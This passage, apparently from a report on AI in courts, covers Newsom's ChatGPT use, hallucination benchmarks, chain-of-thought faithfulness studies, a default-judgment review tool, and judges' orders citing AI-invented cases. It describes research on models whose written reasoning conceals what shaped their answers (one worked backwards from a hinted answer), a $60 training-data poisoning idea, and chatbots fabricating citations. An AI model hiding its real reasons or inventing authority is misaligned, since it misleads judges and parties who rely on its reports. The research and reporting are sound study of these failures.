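Newsom said at a later panel discussion, according to Harvard Law School, that he had started with dictionaries but could not work out from them what makes something landscaping. He and his law clerk, Alana Frederick, then tried ChatGPT, at first mostly for fun. He came to take its answer seriously because developers train these models on millions of real-world texts, which may make them a guide to how ordinary people use a word.

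The ordinary meaning of "landscaping" is a well-bounded question. Answering it requires no facts from the record, and a judge can compare the answer with dictionaries and their own sense of English. The answer also does not decide who wins. Newsom said that judges should not go further and ask ChatGPT to answer the question the case presents. He came close to doing so himself. He reports in his concurrence that he also asked whether installing an in-ground trampoline was landscaping, and ChatGPT answered yes. That answer did not affect the outcome, because the court relied on Snell's insurance application, in which he had said that he did no work on recreational or playground equipment.

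Carissa Chen, who is studying economics at Harvard and law at Yale, told the same panel that models are too unstable to stand in for an ordinary reader. She had put 100 questions of interpretation to 16 commercial models in more than 800,000 queries. The answers changed over time and in response to irrelevant text. For example, telling a model that red is the best colour in the world affected its answer on whether a tomato is a vegetable. She also cited research suggesting that someone could plant a false fact in a model's training data for as little as $60, and an insurer with the same word in thousands of policies would have a reason to do so.

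Frederick replied that prediction is useful here, provided the training data come from experiments on how people understand language. General chatbots do not meet that condition, so her reply supports building a special model more than it supports using ChatGPT. Chen's experiment tested ultimate questions rather than the more general ones Newsom favours. Joel Erickson, who helped design it, expects general questions to show the same instability but called for a study that includes them.

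Newsom has kept to his view. Policyholder Pulse's *AI and Insurance Policy Interpretation After Snell v. United Specialty* quotes him as writing that models are not perfect but that "it would be myopic to ignore them". Chen suggests that agreement among many models across different prompts may point to a real shared meaning, as with whether a car is a vehicle. However, models learn from much of the same text, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, and few judges need help with a question as easy as whether a car is a vehicle.

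Judges who look for ordinary meaning usually want the meaning words had when the document was written, so a model trained largely on recent text suits a recent insurance policy much better than a statute from 1870.

### When the model does not know

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measures how often they guess when they do not know the answer to a factual question. The questions come from six fields, one of which is law. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) defines the "hallucination rate" as

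wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The rate excludes questions the model answered correctly. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, at 4%, and Gemini 4 Carbon's was 11%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had a rate of 50% in late October, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put GPT-6.2 Sol at 55% and GPT-6.2 Astra at 59%.

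A rate of 59% means that, of the questions a model did not get right, it answered 59% wrongly and declined to answer the rest. It is not the share of the model's answers that are wrong. Suppose two models each get 600 of 1,000 questions right. With a rate of 59%, the first gives 236 wrong answers, about 28% of all the answers it gives. The second, with a rate of 4%, gives 16, or under 3%. A judge can therefore rely far more on the second model's answers, even though both models get the same number of questions right.

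These rates change quickly. Gemini 3 Pro's was 88% in November 2025, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. The company that runs the benchmark has since removed the questions that had become too easy, so the comparison is rough. A court that picks a product for its low rate needs to check the rate again whenever the vendor changes the underlying model.

The test measures what a model can recall, and a model may do much better when it has the documents. Harvey LAB-AA v1.1, a 2026 test of legal work, has 120 tasks in 24 practice areas, and work with a material hallucination, such as an invented citation, gets no credit. GPT-6.2 Astra passed at more than twice the rate of Claude Fable 5.2, according to OpenAI's figures in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). So a model that guesses freely from memory can still be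 one of the better models at working from documents. Harvey LAB-AA tests AI models on lawyers' assignments and does not measure the error rate of the research products that courts buy.

How sure a system should be before it answers depends on how much harm a mistake would do. If a wrong answer does k times as much harm as a right one does good, and not answering does neither, answering is worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above k/(k + 1). Artificial Analysis publishes a net score that counts a wrong answer as heavily as a right one, so a guess improves the expected score whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right. A court that considers a wrong statement of law nine times as harmful as a right one is useful should want 90%. The system's own wording is a poor guide to whether it has reached that level. A model generates "clearly" and "probably" in the same way as the rest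 of the text, and only testing can show how often answers containing "clearly" are right.

When a court's system falls short of the threshold, a reply that explains why is more useful to the judge than "I am not certain." For the carpet question, the system could say that its search found no Texas appellate decision on carpet stains, that the database ends in June 2026, and that the answer may depend on the carpet's age, which was not in the question. The judge could then search another database, or find the carpet's age in the file and ask again.

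## Explanations and citations that a judge can check

A language model usually gives reasons for its answers. Asked about the stained carpet, it may reply that the landlord can deduct because the carpet was nearly new and the stain goes beyond ordinary wear. Nobody can confirm by reading these reasons that they describe how the model reached its answer, though a judge may assume they do. If the model instead cites page 3 of the inspection report, where both parties signed a description of the carpet as new, the judge can check that page. If the page supports the conclusion, how the model reached it matters much less.

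### Stated reasons and actual causes

Many models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) treats such an explanation as faithful if it identifies every factor that mattered to the output and correctly describes how those factors led to it. Changing a stated step should therefore change the conclusion.

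Researchers usually test whether a model's written reasoning reveals what influenced its answer by adding a hint, such as "the answer is C", to a multiple-choice question. They check whether the model's answer changes, then look for the hint in its reasoning. In one such test that Barez and colleagues cite, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. In another experiment, researchers gave a model a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4 and traced its internal computation. The model had worked backwards from the hint, producing an intermediate value of 0.8 because that value would lead to 4, but its written reasoning looked like an ordinary derivation.

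In court, the hint could be the landlord's brief, pasted above the question. The model's reasons might include only the lease and the carpet, even if the brief changed the answer.

These models date from early 2025, and Barez and colleagues acknowledge other researchers' warning that hint tests can overstate the problem. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reports that models trained to reason at length do better than others but are "far from perfect". *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) notes that reasoning also tends to be faithful when the model needs it to get the answer, though models can keep producing steps long after the answer is fixed. The written steps of a long interest calculation are therefore more likely to reflect how the model got its answer than a paragraph on whether a stain counts as damage.

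One way to test a stated cause is to change it and ask the model again. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) applies this test to thousands of unexpected model behaviours. In one example, 26 of 30 responses from Google's Gemma 3 misdescribed what a short computer program does. When the researchers renamed two of the program's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", only 1 of 30 responses made the error, so the names had misled the model.

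A clerk could remove the landlord's brief and ask the AI system the question again. One changed answer proves little, because answers vary even when the input stays the same, so the researchers collected 30 responses to each version. The method shows what changes the answer, but not whether the answer is right.

### How explanations and sources affect readers

Readers easily mistake reasons that support a model's answer for a description of how the model reached it. Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT. Nine treated its replies as at least somewhat faithful accounts of how it had reached its answers. Three others, who all knew a lot about language models, firmly rejected that idea.

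The researchers then ran an experiment with 308 American adults. Each answered eight difficult yes-or-no questions with help from a fictional AI, which was wrong half the time. Its answer came alone, with an explanation, with links to three sources, or with both.

| What came with the AI's answer | People correct when the AI was right | People correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% |
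| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% |

An explanation made people more likely to agree with the AI, whether the AI's answer was right or wrong. Kim and colleagues count any agreement with a wrong answer as over-reliance, even though they chose questions that most people get wrong without help.

Sources helped in both situations, although 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on one. When the AI was wrong, participants were right 37.0% of the time if they had clicked on a source and 24.2% if they had not. Some of that difference may reflect the kind of person who clicks. The links in the experiment were all real and mostly accurate, which a court cannot assume about every product.

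The results do not mean that a court should remove explanations from its tools. Adding an explanation to the sources lowered performance by 8.7 points when the AI was wrong and raised it by 6.5 when the AI was right. Based on these figures, explanations help overall if the AI is right more than about 57% of the time, and a court would be unlikely to use a less accurate tool.

Contradictions in an explanation helped people catch wrong answers. One wrong reply put more than two-thirds of South America's population in Brazil, but the figures it gave, 213 million out of 430 million, come to about half. When a wrong answer came with a contradictory explanation, 30.3% of people still got the question right, compared with 16.7% when the explanation was consistent. Wrong answers from a newer model would therefore be harder to catch if it explained them more consistently.

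### How the Default Assistant builds a citation

A default judgment is a ruling for the plaintiff that a court makes because the defendant never responded. Defendants respond in only 6% of debt collection cases at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County, so usually only the court checks the plaintiff's papers. Many of these plaintiffs are debt buyers, companies that buy unpaid debts from lenders. California law requires them to document the balance, the date of the last payment and each transfer of the debt, among other things.

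In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) audited 188 default judgments that the court had granted to debt buyers. In 4% of the cases, a major defect, such as a claim filed too late, should have prevented judgment. In 10% the judgment should have been for less money, and in 32% the plaintiff should have corrected the papers first.

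Three law students independently checked each case using guidelines that the researchers had developed with judges and court attorneys, and the researchers treated the majority view as correct. The students agreed on most individual points, but their agreement was weaker after accounting for chance. On whether the evidence supported the claimed balance, they scored 0.50 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The majority answers used in the audit therefore contain some errors.

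The researchers, most of them at Stanford, worked with the court's judges and attorneys to build a tool called the Default Assistant. Stanford Law School describes its purpose as augmenting human review, not replacing it. The tool works in five steps:

1. Software converts the filings, about 55 pages per case, into text and stores them page by page.
2. For each point the law requires, a search retrieves the four or ten most relevant pages.
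3. A language model, GPT-4.1, picks out quotes and tables from those pages that bear on the point.
4. The software looks for each passage in the original filing, replaces the model's version with the exact text, and discards anything it cannot find.
5. The model then writes a recommendation, "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied", with a short explanation that cites the remaining passages.

For example, the reviewer sees that page 2 of the complaint dates the last payment to 4 December 2022, and can open that page with the sentence highlighted. Earlier research found that models make fewer unsupported claims when they select evidence before writing than when they write and cite at the same time. Step 4 discards any quote that does not appear in the filing, and this check does not depend on the model's judgement.

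This check shows only that the quote is genuine. The model may still have misread it, or a page that the search did not retrieve may contradict it. A "Not Satisfied" recommendation can be harder to verify than a "Satisfied" one, because it may rest on the tool's failure to find evidence. No quote can prove that evidence is missing, so the reviewer has to look through the file.

Schwartz (2026), a California judge, writes in *Can AI reduce the work it creates?* that a court should be able to see what an AI system reviewed, what rule it applied and why it flagged an issue or failed to. A list of the retrieved pages would help explain why the system missed an issue, since a reviewer could see which pages it had not retrieved. Schwartz also warns that a mistake built into a court-wide tool will recur far more consistently than a single judge's mistake.

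### What the trial found

Worledge and colleagues tested the tool on 66 law students in a four-hour session. A research attorney from the court helped design the 80-minute training. The researchers then randomly assigned the students to work with or without the tool and gave each student 12 cases, with up to ten minutes per case. Both groups used the same website and checklist, and the comparison covers 204 case evaluations from each group.

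With the assistant, average accuracy per requirement rose by 5.3 percentage points, from about 88% to about 94%. The average time per requirement fell by 12.8 seconds, or 25.9%. Students' confidence did not change significantly. The table shows the results for each requirement, with defect counts calculated from the published percentages.

| Requirement | Students alone | Assistant alone | Students with assistant | Time saved | Defects found without and with the assistant |
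|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment date and time limit | 78% | 87% | 88% | 34% | 29 and 31 of 32 |
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 94% | 95% | 30% | 11 and 12 of 14 |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 89% | 92% | 31% | 13 and 12 of 19 |
| Chain of ownership of the debt | 88% | 92% | 93% | 18% | 3 and 3 of 6 |
| Proof that the debtor agreed to the debt | 95% | 96% | 98% | 7% | none to find |
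| Sworn declaration | 97% | 98% | 99% | 30% | none to find |
| Request matches the complaint | 90% | 93% | 91% | 24% | 11 and 17 of 18 |

The gains in accuracy were statistically significant for the first three requirements. The time savings were significant for every requirement except the chain of ownership and the debtor's agreement.

Recall, the share of real defects that reviewers find, did not improve for the debtor's address or the chain of ownership. Overall, students with the assistant found 75 of 89 defects, compared with 67 for those without it. Six of the eight extra defects concerned one requirement, that the plaintiff not request more than the complaint had asked for. The numbers are small enough that a few cases could change the results. *AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments* (2026), an earlier analysis of the same experiment with a slightly larger set of cases,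 reported that recall for the balance fell instead of rising.

Most of the improvement came from fewer wrong rejections, in which a student found fault with a requirement that the plaintiff had met. The group without the assistant made about 165 errors across all requirements, and the group with it made about 90. Of the 75 or so errors avoided, about 67 were wrong rejections and only 8 were missed defects. Debt buyers with valid claims therefore gained the most from the extra accuracy.

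The court, by contrast, had not rejected any of a random sample of 92 requests on the requirements in the audit, although 6 had major defects. The assistant mainly corrected the mistake of wrongly rejecting requests, which the students made often and the court seems to make rarely. Worledge and colleagues think that because the students rejected requests so readily, the assistant may have had less room to improve how well they found defects than it would have in court. That is plausible, but the trial did not test it.

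The assistant's recommendations were wrong about 100 times out of roughly 1,430. According to Worledge and colleagues, students caught most of these errors but followed some in cases that unassisted students had got right. This over-reliance affected only a few cases per requirement, and the benefit from correct advice outweighed it. If students followed fewer than half of the wrong recommendations, then at least 40 or so of their 90 errors came from rejecting correct ones. Greater distrust of the tool would therefore not necessarily make reviewers more accurate.

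The researchers also replaced defendants' names in 155 cases with names that suggest different races and genders. The assistant's average accuracy changed by less than one percentage point. The researchers did not test other clues to a person's background, such as addresses.

Law students stood in for court staff, who often have months of experience with these cases. The students also had a checklist, which the court's standard procedure lacks, and up to ten minutes per case, while the court's attorneys spend about four. Students with the assistant took around 37 seconds per requirement, or a little over four minutes for all seven, about as long as the attorneys take now. The tool may therefore improve the court's accuracy without saving much time.

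Worledge and colleagues suggest that the assistant might find relatively more defects under a shorter time limit, because people working without it would have to skip more. But reviewers in a hurry would also have less time to open the citations, and a single session cannot show whether they would still open them after several months. The team is planning a year-long study in the court.

### When checking is quicker than finding

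According to Worledge and colleagues, the four requirements with the largest time savings all involve searching several pages for a specific fact. Proof that the debtor agreed to the debt is usually in one place, so the assistant saved little time on that requirement. Checking the chain of ownership takes more reasoning. The researchers suggest looking for tasks in which people can verify an answer faster than they can find it.

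Suppose finding an answer without help takes f seconds and checking the tool's answer takes c. If a share w of the tool's answers is wrong, and the check always reveals this, the reviewer spends c seconds on every answer and another f on each wrong one. The tool saves time when

c + wf < f, or c < (1 − w)f

The assistant was wrong about the last payment date and time limit in 13% of evaluations. If finding the answer without the assistant takes a minute, checking the assistant's answer has to take less than about 52 seconds to save time.

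The time limit passes this test fairly easily. A debt buyer in California generally has four years from the last payment to sue. If the tool cites a last payment on 4 December 2020 and the plaintiff filed on 10 January 2025, the reviewer can confirm both dates and see that the claim is five weeks late. But suppose an account statement on page 41 records another payment in February 2021. The claim is then in time, and the tool's answer is wrong even though its quote is genuine and its arithmetic is correct. A reviewer who opens only the cited page will miss this, so a check does not always reveal the error. The tool would be safer if it listed every payment in the file instead of only the one that supports its answer.

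Citations help a judge much less with conclusions about credibility. Suppose a tenant testifies that the carpet was already stained when she moved in, and the landlord denies it. A tool could report that the tenant gave two different dates for first noticing the stain and cite both pages of the transcript. The judge can check those citations in a minute, but neither page shows whether she lied or simply misremembered a date. To check a conclusion that she is not credible, the judge would have to do the whole assessment, weighing her testimony against the landlord's and the rest of the evidence.

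The citations could even do harm if the tool listed four inconsistencies in the tenant's testimony but missed the landlord's. Each citation would be accurate, but the judge would get a one-sided picture. The tool can help the judge find inconsistencies on both sides faster, but deciding who is telling the truth takes as long as before.

### Highlights, summaries and charts about bias

AI can help people read legal documents without recommending a decision. In *Building a Better Lawyer*, Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2024) asked 206 law students to read three legal complaints and answer questions about them. One group had no AI help. The others had a one-sentence AI summary of each complaint, AI highlighting, or both.

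Students who had only highlighting finished in 941 seconds on average, compared with 1,338 seconds for those without help, a reduction of 29.7%. Summaries alone did not save significant time, and adding them to the highlights reduced the benefit. Accuracy was between 85% and 88% in every group.

The highlighting came from the model that wrote the summaries, with darker shading on words that had more influence on its output. It therefore partly described the model's process, but the students used it to read the complaint. It is unclear why the highlighting helped, because the researchers found some evidence against the obvious explanation that it pointed to the answers.

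The result is weak evidence about the summaries that courts can get today. The experiment took place in early 2022, and a one-sentence summary could not contain most of the details in the questions, such as the state where a company had its address for service. Nielsen and colleagues also used only complaints whose summaries two attorneys had judged ready for publication, so the experiment does not show what happens when a summary is wrong or the highlighting misses the important paragraph.

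An explanation can also concern the tool itself. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) tested a chart showing how far an AI favoured one ethnic group over another. They asked 48 Americans without special expertise to grant or deny parole to invented candidates based on the Broward County data behind the COMPAS dispute. Each participant decided 8 cases alone, 16 with an AI recommendation, and 32 with both a recommendation and a chart. They made the recommendations right half the time and generated the charts from random numbers.

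Overall accuracy stayed at about 60% in all three conditions. The charts did not significantly reduce how often participants agreed with the AI, and participants rated the system as harder to use. The average share of parole denials that were justified rose from 45% without AI to 63% with the charts.

The main finding was that people treated Black and white candidates more equally. The average gap between a participant's accuracy for Black and white candidates fell from 27 percentage points without AI to 17 with recommendations and 11 with charts. But the number of decisions doubled at each step, and small samples produce large gaps by chance. In 8 decisions, a participant judges only 4 candidates from each group, so one different decision changes the accuracy for that group by 25 points. Someone with no racial bias who was right 60% of the time would show average gaps of about 27, 19 and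 14 points over 8, 16 and 32 decisions. Daish and colleagues report that a simulation before the study found no significant effect from the different numbers of decisions. Still, the measured gaps are no larger than chance alone would produce, and only a repeat with equal numbers of decisions could show whether the charts made anyone fairer.

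## Clerks, interns and the record of how AI was used

People who use the Default Assistant can see which sentences are machine-generated because the tool displays them as recommendations with links to the filing. In chambers, this information can be lost the first time someone passes the text on. For example, an intern might paste a chatbot's answer into a memo, and a law clerk might copy two paragraphs of the memo into a draft opinion, which the judge then receives in the clerk's usual format. This can happen without anyone hiding anything, because an ordinary memo has no place to record where a paragraph came from.

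How carefully people check a text depends on where they think it came from. Suppose an intern's memo cites 20 cases, three of which do not exist. A clerk who believes the intern found them in a legal database will mostly worry about typing errors and may look up five, with about a 40% chance of finding none of the invented cases. A clerk who knows that ChatGPT supplied the list has good reason to look up all 20. If somebody has already removed two of the invented cases, a clerk who looks up five of the remaining 18 will miss the third about 72% of the time.

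The best evidence of how this goes wrong comes from two US federal court orders issued in 2025. That October, Senator Chuck Grassley, chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee, asked the judges who issued them about AI. They replied through the Administrative Office of the US Courts, the federal judiciary's central agency.

### An intern's research in New Jersey

The first order came in a shareholder suit accusing the directors and officers of CorMedix, a drug company, of misleading investors. Judge Julien Neals refused to dismiss the suit on 30 June 2025. Three weeks later a defence lawyer wrote to him about errors in the opinion. Grassley (2025) listed three kinds: remarks the defendants said they had never made, quotations that did not appear in the cited decisions, and misstated case outcomes. The lawyer's letter did not mention AI, according to Law360's *Grassley Probes Judges' Possible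 AI Use In Faulty Rulings*. Neals withdrew the opinion the day after the letter, and in late August he issued a corrected one with the same result.

In his reply, Neals (2025) explained that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research on the case without permission or disclosure. Both the law school and Neals's chambers prohibited this, though Neals had told his staff about the ban only orally. Drafts in his chambers normally go through several levels of review, including cite-checking software, but someone docketed this one by mistake at an early stage. Neals did not identify who did so or say whether he had read the draft himself. He has since put the ban in writing for clerks and interns and strengthened the review.

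A written ban is clearer than a spoken one, but an intern who breaks it has a reason to keep quiet, so the review has to catch invented material in drafts that everyone believes to be human work. The limits of the ban are also unclear. Neals distinguishes generative AI from ordinary research tools, such as his own cite-checking software, that now include AI whether the user wants it or not. A clerk who gets a written answer from a legal research product still has to work out whether the ban covers it.

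The corrected opinion has a footnote about the withdrawn draft, but the sentence Neals quotes from it does not mention ChatGPT. His explanation became public only through Grassley's inquiry, when the Senate Judiciary Committee published both judges' letters in *Grassley Releases Judges' Responses Owning Up to AI Use*.

### A clerk's draft in Mississippi

The second order concerned House Bill 1193, a Mississippi law that restricts diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programmes in public schools and universities. Teachers, students, parents and organisations sued the state in June 2025. On 20 July Judge Henry Wingate blocked the law with a temporary restraining order, an emergency measure that lasts until the court can consider the matter more fully.

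Arrington (2026), in *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate*, lists the errors in the order. It named 11 plaintiffs who had never been parties, including the Mississippi Library Association, and two defendants whom nobody had sued. It cited declarations (written statements under oath) from four people who do not appear in the record, and quoted four phrases that are not in the law, such as "institutional bias". It also stated, without evidence, that three universities had cancelled programmes. Many of these details were plausible. A library association might well have joined such a suit, so a judge who read the order without checking it against the complaint could easily have missed the error.

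The state's lawyers pointed out the problems two days later. Wingate replaced the order the next day with a version still dated 20 July. He then refused to put the original back on the docket, called the mistakes clerical and ruled that the court did not have to explain them, as Katherine Smith (2025) reported in *Mississippi Judge Won't Explain TRO Errors In Suit Over DEI*.

In October, Wingate (2025) wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search product, as a drafting assistant to pull together public information from the docket. He blamed the errors on an early draft being posted without the usual review. He did not say whether he knew the clerk had used AI. His letter and Neals's describe the skipped review in almost the same words, including an identical sentence about a draft that should never have been docketed, so they are weaker evidence than two independent accounts would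 be.

A misfiled draft also does not explain the replacement order, which still cited a nonexistent 1974 appeals decision, *Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk*. The newspaper Mississippi Today reported this on 28 July 2025. *"Federal Judge's Order" "Lists Incorrect Parties," Includes "Wrong Quotes" and Nonexistent Cases* (2025), a post on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy, noted the report at the time. Either the reviewers missed the citation in a document they already knew to be unreliable, or nobody reviewed it. Wingate's letter, written nearly three months after the newspaper's report, does not mention *Cousins*.

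Wingate now has a second law clerk review every draft before he sees it, and the final draft comes with a Westlaw printout of each cited case. The printout requirement would have exposed *Cousins*, because Westlaw has no such case. Catching most of the other errors in the two orders requires a different check.

| Error | What would expose it |
|---|---|
| A case that does not exist | Trying to print it |
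| A quotation that is not in the cited decision | Finding the quoted words in the printout |
| A misstated outcome | Reading how the decision ends |
| Phrases that are not in the statute | Searching the text of the statute |
| Plaintiffs who never sued | Comparing the order with the complaint |
| Declarations by people not in the record | Opening each declaration on the docket |

Only the first follows automatically from the printing rule. The rest depend on what the second clerk does with the draft, which Wingate did not specify.

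### The Fifth Circuit's ruling

In August 2025 Wingate issued a preliminary injunction blocking parts of the law while the lawsuit continued. The injunction incorporated the replacement order by reference, so the invented case became part of it too. The state appealed to the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi.

The dispute about AI there was over whether the invented material had affected the decision. Wingate had written that the mistakes came from a failure to confirm information and did not affect the core reasoning or the result. At oral argument, one judge asked whether the panel could be confident that made-up citations had not swayed the decision (Brewer, 2026, *5th Circ. Judge Hints Court Order With AI Errors Can't Stand*). In *Loomis*, the Wisconsin court had accepted a similar assurance about the COMPAS score.

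On 22 October 2026, in *Jackson Federation of Teachers v. Fitch*, the Fifth Circuit vacated the injunction and ordered the case reassigned to another judge. The majority observed that Wingate had never explained why he had included irrelevant material, or why the order was still justified without it. It applied two tests for reassignment. Under the first, it considered whether Wingate would find it hard to set aside his earlier views, whether sending the case back to him would lower public esteem for the courts, and whether the benefit of a new judge outweighed the duplicated work. National Law Review's *LEGAL ANALYSIS SO POOR THAT IT HARDLY DESERVES THE LABEL* (2026) reprints these passages. The majority reasoned that an embarrassed judge would be tempted to prove that the original result had been right. It also found that an objective observer might question the impartiality of the proceedings.

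The ruling concerned more than AI. The majority also found that Wingate had misapplied Supreme Court precedent and had accepted the plaintiffs' claims while barely considering the state's arguments. It is unclear whether one invented citation in an otherwise sound injunction would have led to the same result. Judge Jerry Smith wrote the opinion and one colleague joined it. The third judge, Catharina Haynes, joined only the final paragraph, so all three supported reassigning the case to a new judge, but only two supported the criticism. The panel did not decide whether the law is constitutional.

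Much of the harm fell on the plaintiffs, who lost their injunction although they had not written the false material. Mississippi could enforce the law once the time for seeking a rehearing ran out, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Federal appeals court clears way for Mississippi schools to enforce DEI ban* (2026). The panel did not sanction Wingate, although lawyers who file invented citations can face fines and referral to the bar (Robinson, *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties*, 2026).

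The appeals court could compare the two versions of the restraining order only because the state had attached the original to a later motion. The majority wrote in a footnote that it was "grateful, and, indeed, lucky". Both Neals and Wingate had removed their flawed orders from public view so that nobody, including people without lawyers, would cite them. The concern is reasonable, but a court can address it by leaving the old order on the docket and marking it as superseded, which is what the state had asked Wingate to do.

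### Errors from outside chambers

A judge can make the same mistake without staff. According to Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026), an Oklahoma state judge told an investigator that he had used ChatGPT for research and that an order he drafted cited two cases that do not exist. Because he did the research himself, he knew it came from ChatGPT without needing a label from staff, but the invented citations still got into the order.

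In other cases the court used no AI, and invented law came in through the lawyers. Many American trial courts ask one side to write up the order after a hearing, and the judge signs it. *Torres Campos v. Munoz*, a California dispute over visits to a Labrador called Kyra, shows how far a false citation can travel this way. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California Appeals Court Upholds Trial Court Order That Cited Hallucinated Cases* (2026) traces the route:

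1. A blogger's article on Reddit cited a California Supreme Court decision, *Marriage of Twigg*, that does not exist.
2. A paralegal sent the article to Munoz, the dog's owner. Her lawyer cited *Twigg* in a letter, and Munoz cited an invented case in a declaration to the court.
3. Torres, her former partner, lost. The court told his lawyer to write up the order, and the lawyer copied *Twigg* and another false citation into it.
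4. A court commissioner, sitting as a temporary judge, approved the order.
5. On appeal, Munoz's lawyer defended *Twigg* as genuine. She later explained that she had assumed the citations in the official record "had already been vetted".

By the last step, the court's approval had become the reason to trust a citation that nobody had checked. The lawyer had also supplied a false decision date and further false references for *Twigg*, and she never explained where she got them.

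The appeals court held that a judge who materially relies on fictitious authority abuses their discretion. It still upheld the order, because Torres's lawyer had submitted the false citations and objected far too late, and because the result might have been the same without them. A week later it added a footnote saying that even judges and court staff who do not use generative AI must check the citations in orders that lawyers propose, according to Infobae's *Un tribunal californiano sanciona a una abogada tras descubrir citas ficticias* (2026). Yvonne Campos, a San Diego judge, said at a conference that the decision put judges on notice that signing unchecked AI-generated work is grounds for discipline, according to Saxena's *U.S. Courts Navigate Internal AI Adoption as Caseloads Surge* (2026). The footnote does not mention discipline.

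The outcome was different in *H.C. v. Contreras*, where the other side had objected in time. A mother asked for a protective order for her son against his father. The father's lawyer cited a nonexistent case and misstated the statute, and the mother's lawyer promptly told the judge. The judge copied the passage anyway, replacing the mother's name with "Mother" and keeping a spacing error. A California appeals court reversed the ruling in May 2026, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *California Judge "Cited and Relied on a Fictitious Case" Submitted by Lawyer* (2026) recounts. The warning about the exact citation gave the judge much more information than a label saying that AI may have produced the text would have.

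Georgia's Supreme Court dealt with a more serious case the same month. Hannah Payne, who is serving a life sentence for murder, had asked for a new trial. The trial court refused in an order that a prosecutor had largely written and that contained AI-generated citations she had not verified. The Supreme Court vacated the order, told the trial court to issue another without false citations, and suspended the prosecutor from practising before it. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Georgia High Court Admonishes D.A.'s Office, Over "Vehement" Dissent* (2026), the court also urged trial judges to keep in mind, when reviewing proposed orders, that a lawyer may have used AI to write them.

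### What a note to the judge should contain

The US federal judiciary issued interim guidance on AI for all judges and their staff on 31 July 2025, eleven days after the Mississippi order. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) told the Senate that the guidance warns against delegating core judicial functions, such as deciding cases, and advises extreme caution on novel legal questions. Under the guidance, users should independently verify everything the AI produces and consider whether to disclose its use, and to whom. They and whoever approved the use remain accountable for the work. The Administrative Office described these suggestions as temporary, until it could develop permanent policy.

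Staff who follow this advice still have to decide what to tell the judge. "I used AI for this memo" is too vague, because the judge cannot tell which paragraphs to doubt or what kind of error to look for. In the age discrimination case from the opening section, a clerk asked an AI tool to find remarks about age in the transcripts. A useful note on that work would cover the following points.

| What to record | Example | Why the judge needs it |
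|---|---|---|
| Place in the memo | Paragraphs 12 to 14 | Separates the tool's work from the clerk's |
| Tool and date | The product's name, its version if known, 3 March | Shows whether it searched documents or answered from memory |
| Question | The exact words typed | Reveals an assumption on a disputed point |
| Sources | Nine transcripts, but none of the emails | Shows what the tool could not have found |
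| What was checked, and by whom | The clerk opened all six cited pages | Makes one person responsible for each check |
| What nobody checked | Whether the transcripts contain other remarks | Shows where the judge may need to read |

The last row is probably the most valuable. A clerk who writes only that they verified the six remarks has told the truth, but the judge may take it to mean that there are only six. The name of the person who did each check matters because, with several levels of review, each reviewer can become less careful, assuming that another has opened the case.

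The note has to stay with the text. If an intern puts it on a cover sheet, it is left behind when the clerk copies a paragraph into the draft opinion, but a comment attached to the paragraph is more likely to be copied with it. A British tax case in which accountants misused AI led to a similar list for people outside the court. Ross Martin's *Accountants misuse of AI in FTT case* mentions a signed statement that identifies any AI use and confirms verification, together with the names of all contributors.

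No form of note about AI use would have helped with the CorMedix intern, who did not admit to using ChatGPT. A missing note therefore does not show that AI wasn't used, and a judge should have somebody check every citation anyway. Notes are most useful for summaries and lists, where even a full citation check cannot show what the tool left out.

### Telling the parties

Judge Christopher McNall of the First-tier Tribunal, which hears British tax appeals, disclosed in his decision that he had used AI. In August 2025 he had to decide which documents the tax authority, HMRC, must hand over to taxpayers in eleven appeals worth about £15 million. Irish Legal News' *UK tribunal judge uses AI to draft ruling* describes the decision as apparently the first of its kind published in the UK, though the headline suggests a larger role for AI than McNall reported.

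In *VP Evans & Ors v The Commissioners for HMRC*, McNall (2025) wrote that he had mainly used Microsoft's Copilot Chat to summarise the documents, through the judiciary's own platform, which keeps the data private. He treated the summaries as a first draft and satisfied himself that they were accurate. He did not use AI for legal research, and he weighed the arguments and framed the order himself. He considered the case suitable because both sides had put their positions in writing, and he did not have to hear evidence or assess anyone's honesty.

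McNall's disclosure covers most of what a staff note should contain. He named the tool, the task and the person who checked the result, and elsewhere in the decision he listed the five written submissions he had considered. He did not include the instructions he typed or mark which paragraphs began as AI summaries. The parties could still check his account of their arguments against what they had written. They could not test his statement that the judgement was entirely his own, but they could not test that for a judge who never uses AI either.

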